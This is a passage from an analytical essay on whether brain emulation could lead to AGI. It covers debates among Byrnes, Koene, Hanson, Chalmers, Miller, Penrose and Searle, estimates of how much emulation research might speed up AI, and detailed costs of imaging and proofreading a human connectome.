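Nobody has built such probes at the scale he has in mind, so if he is right about them, emulation is a long way behind. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could manage without them. In their roadmap, they proposed scanning dead tissue on a large scale, experimenting on living neurons in the laboratory, and using each to improve a model until it was good enough. If that works, the gap between the two routes is smaller, but building brain-like AI is still less demanding than copying a brain, because its builders can be wrong about most of the brain as long as the result works, while a copy must reproduce every part that matters.

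Emulation could still come first because, as Eth says, it requires more detail but less conceptual understanding than brain-like AI. A team with superb instruments but no idea how thinking works might therefore be able to build an emulation but no other kind of AGI. This photocopier argument depends on whether researchers can get all the details right without working out what those details are for.

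### Byrnes, Koene and Hanson on understanding

In a podcast interview that Byrnes later discussed on LessWrong, Koene said he used to stress that a team need only know how the brain's underlying mechanisms work, scan enough of them and put them together. He now called that a bit naive. It assumes that the team has collected the right data, turned it into the right parameters and put those into the right model. Each of these assumptions needs testing, and to test a model of a human hippocampus, the team has to know quite well how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thinks emulation spares its builders the need to understand any particular person. They must learn a great deal about brains in general, but can then use a scan to fill in the individual.

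Byrnes agreed that understanding would come first, but for a different reason. He thinks emulation is much harder than building AGI on the brain's principles. His *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) says that people working towards emulation would come to understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would presumably do so before the emulation was ready.

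Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, contrasts two kinds of upload. The first is an enormous list of neurons, with their properties and connections, whose functions nobody understands. The second resembles complicated machine-learning software, with readable algorithms and sensibly named variables, and a scan of a person's brain supplies the numbers that hold their memories and habits. Byrnes expects the second kind to be feasible first. Because its code is understandable, other people could modify it, for example by enlarging the cortex or replacing the human drives with a drive to raise a share price. He guesses that if uploads arrived before other brain-like AGI, they would keep their lead for a couple of years at most.

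One of his examples is the reflex that releases milk when a mammal suckles its young. Cells in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, sending a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. That behaviour can be described in one sentence, but building a model that produced the pulses from the properties of individual neurons took decades, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. In the model they published in 2008, dendrites, which normally receive a neuron's inputs, release chemicals that spread to neighbouring cells without passing through synapses. A team copying the cells without knowing about the pulses could easily have left out this chemical release, and would have had no obvious way to notice the omission.

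Byrnes suspects that the brain may have nearly as many odd parts as functional circuits. People who favour copying often assume instead that it uses a few kinds of parts in a vast number of arrangements, which would make the parts easier to study than the circuits. Byrnes also doubts that the brain's basic design includes more than a few thousand distinct functional pieces, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must specify the whole body as well as the brain.

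In a passage Byrnes quotes from *The Age of Em*, Hanson answers that brains evolved to process signals reliably. The physical features that carry signals should therefore be fairly well isolated from the rest of the cell's activity, or random disturbances would keep interfering with thought. Engineers have already used this isolation to build working artificial ears and eyes. Hanson concludes that people will learn to read and emulate the signals of individual cells within a thousand years at most.

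That may well be true given enough time, but a deadline of a thousand years doesn't suggest that emulation will arrive before AGI built directly. Artificial ears are also an odd example for his side. An implant in the inner ear converts sound into electrical pulses that the nerve can use, without copying the cells it replaces, which is closer to building AGI directly than to emulating a brain.

Byrnes's case also has a gap. The milk reflex is easy to describe because it is simple. An AGI would need to be able to understand something like calculus, and nobody can describe in one sentence what the cortex does when a student comes to understand it. Finding the brain's learning algorithm could therefore prove as hard as modelling its cells. Byrnes is more persuasive about copying than about how soon anyone will find the algorithm. He also takes too much from Koene's point, because a researcher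 could know enough about the hippocampus to spot a faulty model without knowing enough to build a mind.

A comment on Byrnes's post describes another way work on emulation could turn into direct AI. The commenter had joined a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading", which wanted to skip the detailed neuroscience. The group would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record everything a mouse does, and train a neural network to control a digital mouse in the same way. Later they would train a second network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. This might be much cheaper than modelling every cell, but it would produce a simulation rather than an emulation. It is also unclear why someone who only wants AGI should use recordings from brains. When another commenter proposed training on human brain activity, Byrnes replied that developers could instead use 100,000 years of YouTube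 videos, whereas brain data was scarce and expensive.

### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

If partial knowledge of the brain would produce brain-like AI, the order in which these technologies arrive matters for safety. Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind, and Eth draws the reasoning as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches a faithful copy. AI written from scratch might be orderly enough for its makers to give it the goals they choose. A partial imitation of the brain would be messier and harder to direct, and it would have no human compassion to make up for that. A faithful copy would be messier still, but it would retain human values.

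Some people who fear that AGI would wipe out humanity conclude that emulation research does harm. They think a finished emulation would be very valuable, because a trustworthy person who could think faster and improve their own abilities might help prevent a disaster. But they expect many partial successes first, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or of a mouse's cortex. An AI company could take such a model, enlarge it and train it for its own purposes. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the scan makes this worse, because it adds ability without making the result any more human. On this argument, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem is bad, and a project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Secrecy would not help much either, because a project this large would take many years and its methods would leak.

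Some companies would be interested in brain data. A neuroscientist at Flourish, which has $500 million in funding, says the company wants to use the data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

Byrnes shares the fear of AGI and accepts much of this, but he thinks a map of a human brain's wiring is worth making whichever side is right about copying. Researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he doubts that AI companies would learn much more about how the cortex learns from a complete map, especially since a map records a single moment. Safety researchers could use the map to learn a lot about the older regions that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion, which are made of many small, unusual groups of cells. Language models offer some support for his view. They remain hard to explain even though researchers can see every weight, so complete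 data about a brain would not automatically reveal its algorithm.

Eth goes further and recommends speeding up part of the work, the development of better probes. He expects brain-like AGI and emulation to arrive fairly close together, with AGI written from scratch much earlier or later. Better probes, he argues, would therefore be more likely to make emulation arrive before brain-like AGI than to make brain-like AGI arrive before AGI written from scratch. This was reasonable in 2017, but it is less convincing now that trained systems are so far ahead of both, because they may reach AGI before either one arrives.

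To quantify the danger, the LessWrong post on emulation and the AI transition estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. The estimate multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the project's share of neuroscience spending.

To estimate the first share, the author lists 20 major innovations in deep learning. Neuroscience directly caused two of them, the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), a design that works well on images. The author sees a weak connection to five more and none to the other 13, which include backpropagation (the standard method of adjusting weights) and the transformer (the design behind today's language models). Neuroscientists studying how the brain computes also spend only about 2% as much as AI developers do. The author's average estimate is 3%, though the author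 thinks zero is the most likely figure. The second share is between 5% and 10%, which is $100 million divided by the $1–2 billion that the author thinks goes to relevant neuroscience each year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Project's share of a year's neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| The two multiplied | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
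| Time by which AGI comes sooner | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The last row is the third row multiplied by 365 days. The post labels the result "per year of AI timeline", which would make the central figure eight days if AGI were ten years away. But the post's own reasoning gives 0.8 days in total. Over ten years, the project would be a tenth as large a share of neuroscience, but neuroscience would have ten times as much AI progress to affect, so these effects cancel out.

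The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. The post uses $2–4 billion for computational neuroscience in one step and $1–2 billion in the next. With the larger budget, the central estimate falls to 0.3–0.5 days. Elsewhere the post cites $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience, which would raise the estimate to about two days. The author says an AI model wrote most of the appendix containing the calculation. None of this changes the answer by more than a few days.

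A bigger problem is that counting innovations arguably greatly understates neuroscience's contribution, since the neural network is only one item out of 20 but nearly all the others are improvements to it. Those who think the research is harmful can also fairly reply that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far because neuroscientists haven't yet learned how the brain does the interesting parts. A project that came close to emulating a brain would have learned how it does them.

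A small average speedup can also include a small chance of a large one. The author considers a 20% chance per decade that a breakthrough in neuroscience brings AI forward by five years. If the project is 7% of one year's spending, it is 0.7% of a decade's, so its chance of causing the breakthrough is 20% of 0.7%, or about 1 in 700. Multiplying that by five years gives an average speedup of 2.6 days. Someone who believes AGI would probably kill everyone could reasonably object to a 1 in 700 chance of losing five years, even if an average of 2.6 days sounds harmless.

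So the estimate and the argument for harm are mostly about different projects. An ordinary $100 million programme of scanning and cell modelling is unlikely to noticeably affect AI. A programme that got most of the way to emulating a human brain might affect it a lot, if AI companies still needed the help by then.

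## The case that a brain cannot be copied well enough

Hanson, Koene and Byrnes disagree about when a team could copy a human brain, but they all assume that it can happen. Other critics doubt that a computer copy would ever be good enough. They don't all mean the same thing by this, because they are answering three different questions:

- Would the copy behave intelligently?
- Would it be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be the copy?
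- Would it be the person whose brain the team scanned?

Only the first question decides whether uploading is a route to AGI, which is defined by what a system can do.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives three premises for the argument that brain emulation will lead to human-level AI: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and an emulation would be an AI of at least human level. A few people reject the first premise because they think something nonphysical helps to control the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter settled. The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller and the physicist Roger Penrose give reasons to doubt the second premise, and the philosopher John Searle rejects the third.

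An emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour, so if intelligence means intelligent behaviour, the third premise is true almost by definition. The second premise, that anyone could build an emulation, is harder to defend.

### Molecules and drugs

Miller, who models brain circuits at Columbia University, made the neuroscientists' case in a 2015 essay in the *New York Times*. He thought an emulation might need the molecular state of every synapse and dendrite. A connectome might give the average strength of a connection, he wrote, but the actual strength varies over time. Synapses and dendrites keep adapting, partly to store what the brain learns and partly to keep it stable and prevent seizures. Chemicals from the brainstem also affect sleep and attention, and hormones affect motivation. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* quotes the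 essay and replies to it.

Miller saw no barrier in principle but suggested the work could take "thousands or even millions of years". In BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain*, the computational neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall warns about variables that researchers might not be able to copy, even at the molecular level.

Some items on Miller's list are less serious than others. Brainstem chemicals and hormones spread widely, so a model might represent their levels with fairly few numbers. A running emulation would vary synapse strengths as the brain does, so their variation isn't a problem in itself, but the emulation would need a starting value for each synapse and the right update rules. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so if each starting value depended on a hundred molecular values, the emulation would need at least 10,000 trillion numbers.

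The foundation replies that a brain is noisy and highly redundant, so it is unlikely to depend on individual molecules. Molecules constantly jostle at random, so the brain could hardly complete a thought that depended on their exact positions. Brains also keep working as neurons die. Where molecular detail does matter, the foundation says, a fixative pumped through the blood vessels can lock the molecules in place within minutes of death. Copying the brain would still require a way to read the preserved information.

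This answer works well for individual molecules, but less well for their quantities. A synapse can keep roughly the same number of receptors while individual receptors are replaced, and that number affects how it responds. Whether a model can tolerate errors in such quantities depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs of similar size, and the model gets each one wrong by about 20%, at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 20% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.2%. If the model instead makes every input 20% too strong, the total is 20% too high, however many inputs there are.

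Drugs such as benzodiazepines act more like errors of the second kind, and some drugs work in tiny quantities. A typical dose of LSD is around 100 micrograms. If 1% of that reaches the brain, it delivers roughly 1.9 million billion molecules, or between 2 and 19 per synapse if spread evenly, yet the dose can change a person's perception and thinking for hours. A brain can tolerate random noise and the loss of many cells but still be very sensitive to a small chemical change that affects all its cells in the same way.

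A defender of emulation can answer that errors this large should be easy to find. LSD also changes how neurons behave in small pieces of living tissue, so a team could compare a simulated piece with a real one and correct the model before building a whole brain. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed this kind of test, called an "imitation game". It would probably catch many mistakes, but it would be less likely to catch a missing chemical signal that matters only during sleep or over weeks of learning, because a slice of tissue in a dish doesn't go through either.

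The foundation also considers what the emulation is for, and its own aim of preserving people has different requirements from AGI. For example, perineuronal nets are meshes around some neurons that may regulate how readily their synapses change. If preservation destroyed these nets, a future team could give the upload "species average" ones, and the person might keep their memories but lose their particular way of learning. An AGI would lose nothing important. But if the team left the nets out altogether, the emulation might keep the person's memories and still fail as an AGI, because it might not learn properly.

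Miller's objection is the most serious one to uploading as a route to AGI, because it concerns behaviour and nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. It does not show that emulation is impossible, and neither he nor the foundation has strong grounds for predicting when it will be achieved.

### Penrose and uncomputable thought

Penrose's objection, unlike Miller's, would hold however good the scan was. He argues that human mathematical understanding is not a computation at all, so no program could reproduce it. The argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which derive statements from fixed assumptions by mechanical rules. If such a system is consistent and covers enough arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove. This "Gödel sentence" amounts to "I am not provable in this system". The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem against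 the idea of a mechanical mind in 1961, and Penrose gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* summarises it, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a formal system, F, captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. So she knows that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures her reasoning.
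3. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But given the first step, F′ can reach everything she can.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

Step 2, the claim that the mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound, is the weakest. Mathematicians make mistakes, sometimes collectively. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed it was wrong until 1890. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that Penrose never clearly explains what "unassailable" means. Without step 2, the mathematician can't get to step 3.

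Paul Benacerraf objected to Lucas's version on different grounds, which apply particularly well to an emulation. A person has to understand a system to write down its Gödel sentence. If F were a list of 86 billion neurons with all their connections, no mathematician could understand it well enough to do this. A mathematician might therefore be a machine and never be able to find her own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could, in principle, help her. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, rejects both versions and argues that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that the mind isn't mechanical.

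Penrose also needs something in the brain that a computer can't simulate. He suggests quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. A conventional computer can in principle simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, however slowly, so his proposal requires new physics as well. The critic S. A. Klein points out that the brain is warm and its proteins are floppy, which makes delicate quantum effects hard to sustain. Klein also notes that Penrose accepts that neurons fire in a classical way. There is no accepted evidence of an uncomputable process in any neuron.

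If Penrose were right, a conventional computer could run neither a brain emulation nor a human-level AI. Chalmers notes that Penrose still regards the brain as mechanical, so engineers might one day build a device that uses the same quantum processes. That would be a way to make an artificial intelligence, but it would require physics that nobody has discovered and a new kind of hardware.

### Intelligence without consciousness

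Searle's objection is that a system can behave correctly without understanding anything. In his best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for handling the symbols. People outside think he understands the language, but he doesn't. Searle also considered a version in which the man operates water pipes arranged like the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought there would still be no understanding, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the brain's activity.

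Even if Searle is right, the Chinese room gives good answers. He might refuse to call the system intelligent, but he could accept that it does everything an intelligent system does. Chalmers likewise sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. A simulated brain might lack experience, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a simulated mathematician's proof would still be as valid as a living mathematician's.

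Supporters of integrated information theory, or IIT, are more explicit about this. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, and Koch also supports it. It starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified, and sets out what a physical system would need in order to have them. *Consciousness* (2014) explains the theory's central measure, Φ (phi). Φ is how much dividing a system changes the way its parts affect one another, when the system is divided where this makes the least difference. If the division changes nothing, Φ is zero and the system has no experience as a whole. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing directly to consciousness. Supporters attribute this to its being made of small modules that work largely independently.

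The measure applies to the physical machine, not to the program it runs. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a conventional computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of IIT, explains that Tononi and Koch hold this view even if the program is "a flawless simulation of a human brain". But IIT's supporters would accept that a silicon brain was conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. They also think AGI may soon match any human ability without being conscious.

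The evidence for IIT comes from brains. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone who is awake, the electrical response is widespread and complex. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes stereotyped. This fits IIT, but it is also compatible with other theories, and it doesn't test IIT's claim about computers. Some critics instead hold that consciousness requires living tissue, a view that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* calls biological naturalism. On this view too, a system could be intelligent and feel nothing, a possibility that Seth takes seriously in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

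Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues for this by imagining a gradual replacement:

1. A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves normally and still claims to be conscious.
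3. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left.
4. Along the way, the person's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have ended it, which seems very unlikely.
6. If it faded, the person might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. This also seems unlikely.
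7. So consciousness probably remains, and the finished upload is conscious.

The argument assumes that a perfect artificial replacement for a neuron is possible, which Chalmers admits is a substantive claim. Penrose would deny it for any replacement that runs a program, and someone who shares Miller's doubts would say that nobody could make one in practice. Supporters of IIT can accept the replacement and reject step 5, because they already expect consciousness to change abruptly in some cases. They predict that if the 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain gradually stopped working, a minimal further loss would at some point split one experience into two.

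Even if Chalmers is right about consciousness, his argument doesn't support uploading as a route to AGI. It assumes replacement parts that do everything the neurons did, and Miller and Penrose dispute whether anyone can make such parts.

### The copy problem

Even if the copy is conscious, it may not be the same person. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves him unharmed, so there are now two of him, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave's brain would turn DigiDave into Dave. But if a surgeon replaced 1% of the brain each month for 100 months, most people would probably say Dave had survived.

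Chalmers leans towards thinking people could survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive a teleporter that destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter, while 31% favoured the view that they would die.

DigiDave has the same abilities on either view, so the copy problem doesn't affect whether he is an AGI. It might discourage people from volunteering for a scan that kills them, but a project aimed only at AGI could use the brain of a donor who had already died.

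## Scanning and tracing a human brain

An AGI project that had a donor's brain would still have to map its wiring. Researchers already have complete wiring maps of worms and flies, and have imaged about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex. A human brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and nobody has yet scanned even a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace its wiring synapse by synapse.

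### How researchers make a connectome

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow the fibres and see the synapses, researchers generally want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Technicians preserve the brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels, usually as the animal dies. For electron microscopy, they also stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. An automatic knife then cuts it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some laboratories instead photograph the exposed face of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer and photograph the new face. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives finer detail in depth but takes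 longer.

A flood-filling network, one common type of program for tracing neurons through the images, starts at a point inside a cell and works outwards, identifying which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell. It has to be extremely reliable, because an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. A program that lost track of an axon once in every 50,000 images, on average, would fail to trace the full length of about 63% of such axons.

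Poor alignment causes many of these errors. The best alignment software misaligns as few as 0.06% of neighbouring image pairs, but that is still about 30 pairs per millimetre of axon. Many of these misalignments will do no harm, because the tracing program can find the axon again on the other side. A lost or torn section is worse, and nobody can cut it again.

Schons writes that proofreaders might spend 20 to 30 minutes correcting the tracing of a fruit-fly neuron, but 40 hours or more on that of a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

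### Electrons, swollen tissue and X-rays

Nearly all existing connectomes were made with electron microscopes. The fastest models split their beam into 91 that scan side by side, recording up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts. Averaged over months, including time for repairs and changing samples, the rate falls to between 100 and 200 million voxels a second.

For expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, loosen the proteins so that they can move apart, and add water to make the tissue swell. They can repeat the process with a second gel. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, but after a 16-fold expansion, 250 nanometres in the swollen tissue corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original.

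In 2025 a team used a version of expansion microscopy called LICONN to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, at a resolution of around 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Their tracing was about as accurate as the best work with electron microscopes. They also labelled particular proteins, which showed whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Another group has imaged more than 20 proteins in a single piece of expanded mouse brain.

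X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so X-ray imaging needs far fewer cuts. The most powerful sources are synchrotrons, large ring-shaped particle accelerators. Researchers have used them to resolve individual synapses in mouse tissue, but only in small samples under special conditions.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy | X-ray microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail shown in brain tissue | Under 10 nm across; depth depends on the cut | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | Under 40 nm |
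| Speed at that detail | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second | Too slow for large volumes so far |
| Molecular information | Very little | More than 20 proteins in one sample | Little so far |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per microscope | A standard laboratory microscope | Time at a synchrotron |

Expansion microscopy looks the most promising for emulation. It is slow now mostly because of the microscope used in the demonstration, which engineers can replace. An electron microscope, by contrast, can't recover molecular information that its stain didn't capture, and a model needs that information to work out how strongly each synapse acts. However, researchers have fully mapped far less wiring with expansion microscopy. LICONN's sample was a thousandth the size of the largest electron-microscope volumes, and swelling can distort tissue in ways that may matter more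 over a whole brain.

### What researchers have mapped so far

| Animal | What researchers have imaged | How much they have proofread |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous systems | About ten connectomes |
| Adult fruit fly | A female brain; a male brain and nerve cord | Both complete |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains, more than once | Still under way in 2025 |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1,700 axons, from a volume with some 120,000 neurons |
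| Human | 1.05 mm³ of temporal cortex | 104 of about 16,000 cells at release |

The worm and fly maps show that the method works from start to finish. The mouse and human samples show that microscopes can image mammalian tissue at the right resolution and that software can find synapses in it, 523 million in the mouse sample and about 150 million in the human one. But an error in tracing a neuron's axon may make the neuron appear to have the wrong partners, so most of the wiring in a volume with 1% of its cells proofread is still an unchecked draft.

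Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample as 0.00007% of the brain in one place and 0.000001% in another. The sample's volume was 1.05 cubic millimetres, which is about 0.00009% of a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The 0.00007% figure is close to this, and would be nearly exact for a large brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres, but 0.000001% is too small by a factor of almost 90.

The next step up is imaging about ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 2–3% of the whole. A project led by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, plans to image up to that much in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. A Harvard-led group is attempting the same volume in the hippocampus. The group appears to have lost support from the US National Institutes of Health in early 2025, though the technical work seems to be continuing.

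Matching a map of a brain to a recording of the same brain's activity is harder. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then imaged that fish's brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the proofreading was unfinished in early 2026.

### Microscope-years for one human brain

If each voxel is 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21. One electron microscope imaging 200 million voxels a second would need 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 190,000 years, to scan the whole brain.

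By the same calculation, one microscope would take 79 years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which matches Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of about four years for 20 such microscopes. This projection may be optimistic. The Allen Institute plans to scan ten cubic millimetres with two microscopes in five years, or one cubic millimetre per microscope per year, whereas a microscope recording 200 million voxels a second would cover about six. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Allen Institute's project also has to develop its methods, but at its planned pace a human brain would take 1.2 million microscope-years.

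| Method | Voxels per second | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 10 nm voxels | 200 million | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 10 nm voxels | 100 million | 380,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 20 nm voxels | 200 million | 24,000 |
| LICONN, as demonstrated | 17 million | 890,000 |
| LICONN tissue, at the speed of a much faster light microscope | 946 million | 16,000 |
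| X-rays, 10 nm voxels, if today's coarse scans kept their speed | 620 million | 62,000 |

As the third row shows, doubling the width of a voxel cuts the work eightfold. But 20 nanometres is the coarsest resolution researchers think would suffice, and the finest axons would be only two or three voxels wide.

LICONN's figure comes from its demonstration, which covered 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. The 16,000 in the next row assumes a machine that nobody has built. ExA-SPIM, a light microscope designed for large pieces of expanded tissue, records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as fast as LICONN, but at a resolution of 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, which is much too coarse for tracing every neuron. Its developers are working on a new lens that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres with more expansion, which would narrow the gap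 but not close it.

If someone does build the combined machine, the time and cost become much more manageable. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs between $175,000 and $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8–4 billion and could finish the imaging in a year. Each extra round of staining and imaging to read more proteins would take roughly another year. The laboratory would also have to prepare a lot of gel, because expanding 1.2 litres of brain 16-fold in every direction produces about 4,900 litres.

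The X-ray figure is the most speculative. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotrons in Asia and the Pacific, can image a cubic millimetre a minute at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres, but has no plans to image individual synapses. One facility working at that rate could cover a human brain in 2.3 years. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, the brain would contain 27,000 times as many voxels, and scanning them at the same number per minute would take about 62,000 years. The rate would probably drop, because finer images need more radiation, which damages the tissue.

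Compression could make the images small enough to store. At two bytes per voxel, they would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Scaling up the human sample's 1.4 petabytes by volume gives a similar figure of 1.6 zettabytes. Software can already compress electron-microscope images by up to 128 times while leaving them good enough to trace neurons. At that limit, 2.4 zettabytes would shrink to about 19 exabytes, which the largest data-centre companies could plausibly hold.

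### Three hundred billion hours of proofreading

Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they proofread in the human sample. At that rate, proofreading the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year. At $10 an hour, the figure Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreading, this would cost about $3 trillion.

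The estimate of 3.5 hours of review per neuron may well be too low for cortical neurons. The human sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick, so most long axons soon left it and reviewers had only part of each cell to check. Neurons in the cerebellum may take less time, since most of them are small and simple. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in about a tenth of its volume. The number of neurons is a poor guide to the total labour, because most of the work is tracing axons and dendrites, and their combined length depends more on the volume of tissue.

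According to Schons, PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google Research released in 2025, handles about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. It proposes many ways to join fragments of neurons, and a second network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, then assesses whether each result has a believable shape. In a preprint, its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed.

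Schons almost certainly means an hour of a person's time, not a computer's. Dividing 67,200 by 84 gives 800 cubic micrometres an hour for the older methods, and at that rate a mouse brain would take 625 million hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. That works out at $11–34 an hour, which is a believable wage.

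| | Mouse brain (500 mm³) | Human brain (1.2 million mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at the older rate | 625 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Hours with PATHFINDER | 7.4 million | 18 billion |
| Cost with PATHFINDER at $10 an hour | $74 million | $180 billion |

With PATHFINDER, a mouse connectome looks affordable, but a human one would still require 18 billion hours of proofreading, or nine million people working for a year. Proofreading would have to become at least ten times faster again before its cost stopped mattering. PATHFINDER's result also comes from high-quality images of mouse cortex, and the method may do worse on human tissue or on a brain with damaged sections.

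Newer tools suggest that the cost will keep falling. In *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia trained a program on corrections that people had made to a map of the male fly's nervous system. The program could deliver 90% of the benefit of one part of the proofreading for 20% of the cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one proofreader four years. This raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points, so the last few per cent can require a lot of labour. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a more modest 33.4% cut in proofreading time, without any training specific to the task.

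Proofreading will probably improve a lot, because it is a software problem and every neuron that people correct becomes training data for the next program. It is less clear when a team could stop, because nobody knows what error rate an emulation can tolerate. Checking for the last errors in a human brain could cost more than fixing all the others.

### Barcodes for neurons

Another approach is to make the neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to carry genes for 18 marker proteins into a mouse's brain. Each neuron takes up a random selection of these genes and makes the corresponding proteins throughout the cell. After the mouse dies, the researchers expand the tissue and stain it in several rounds to see which proteins each piece of neuron contains. Two pieces with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue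 between them is missing.

Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, give about 262,000 possible combinations. E11 Bio tested the method on roughly a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, where it made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. It could also match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, which would help with the lost sections that ruin ordinary tracing.

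A human brain would need more combinations, though fewer than one per neuron. Twenty-five proteins give about 34 million combinations, so on average around 2,600 of the brain's 86 billion neurons would share each barcode. Sharing causes trouble mainly when two neurons with the same barcode touch. If a neuron has 5,000 partners, the chance that at least one shares its barcode is about 1 in 6,700, and even then their positions would often be enough to tell the two apart.

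Delivering the genes is much harder. When injected into the bloodstream, the best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells. The cells must also be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before death. Barcodes are therefore a good way to map mouse brains but a doubtful one for human brains, unless somebody finds a way to label neurons after death.

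### What a connectome costs

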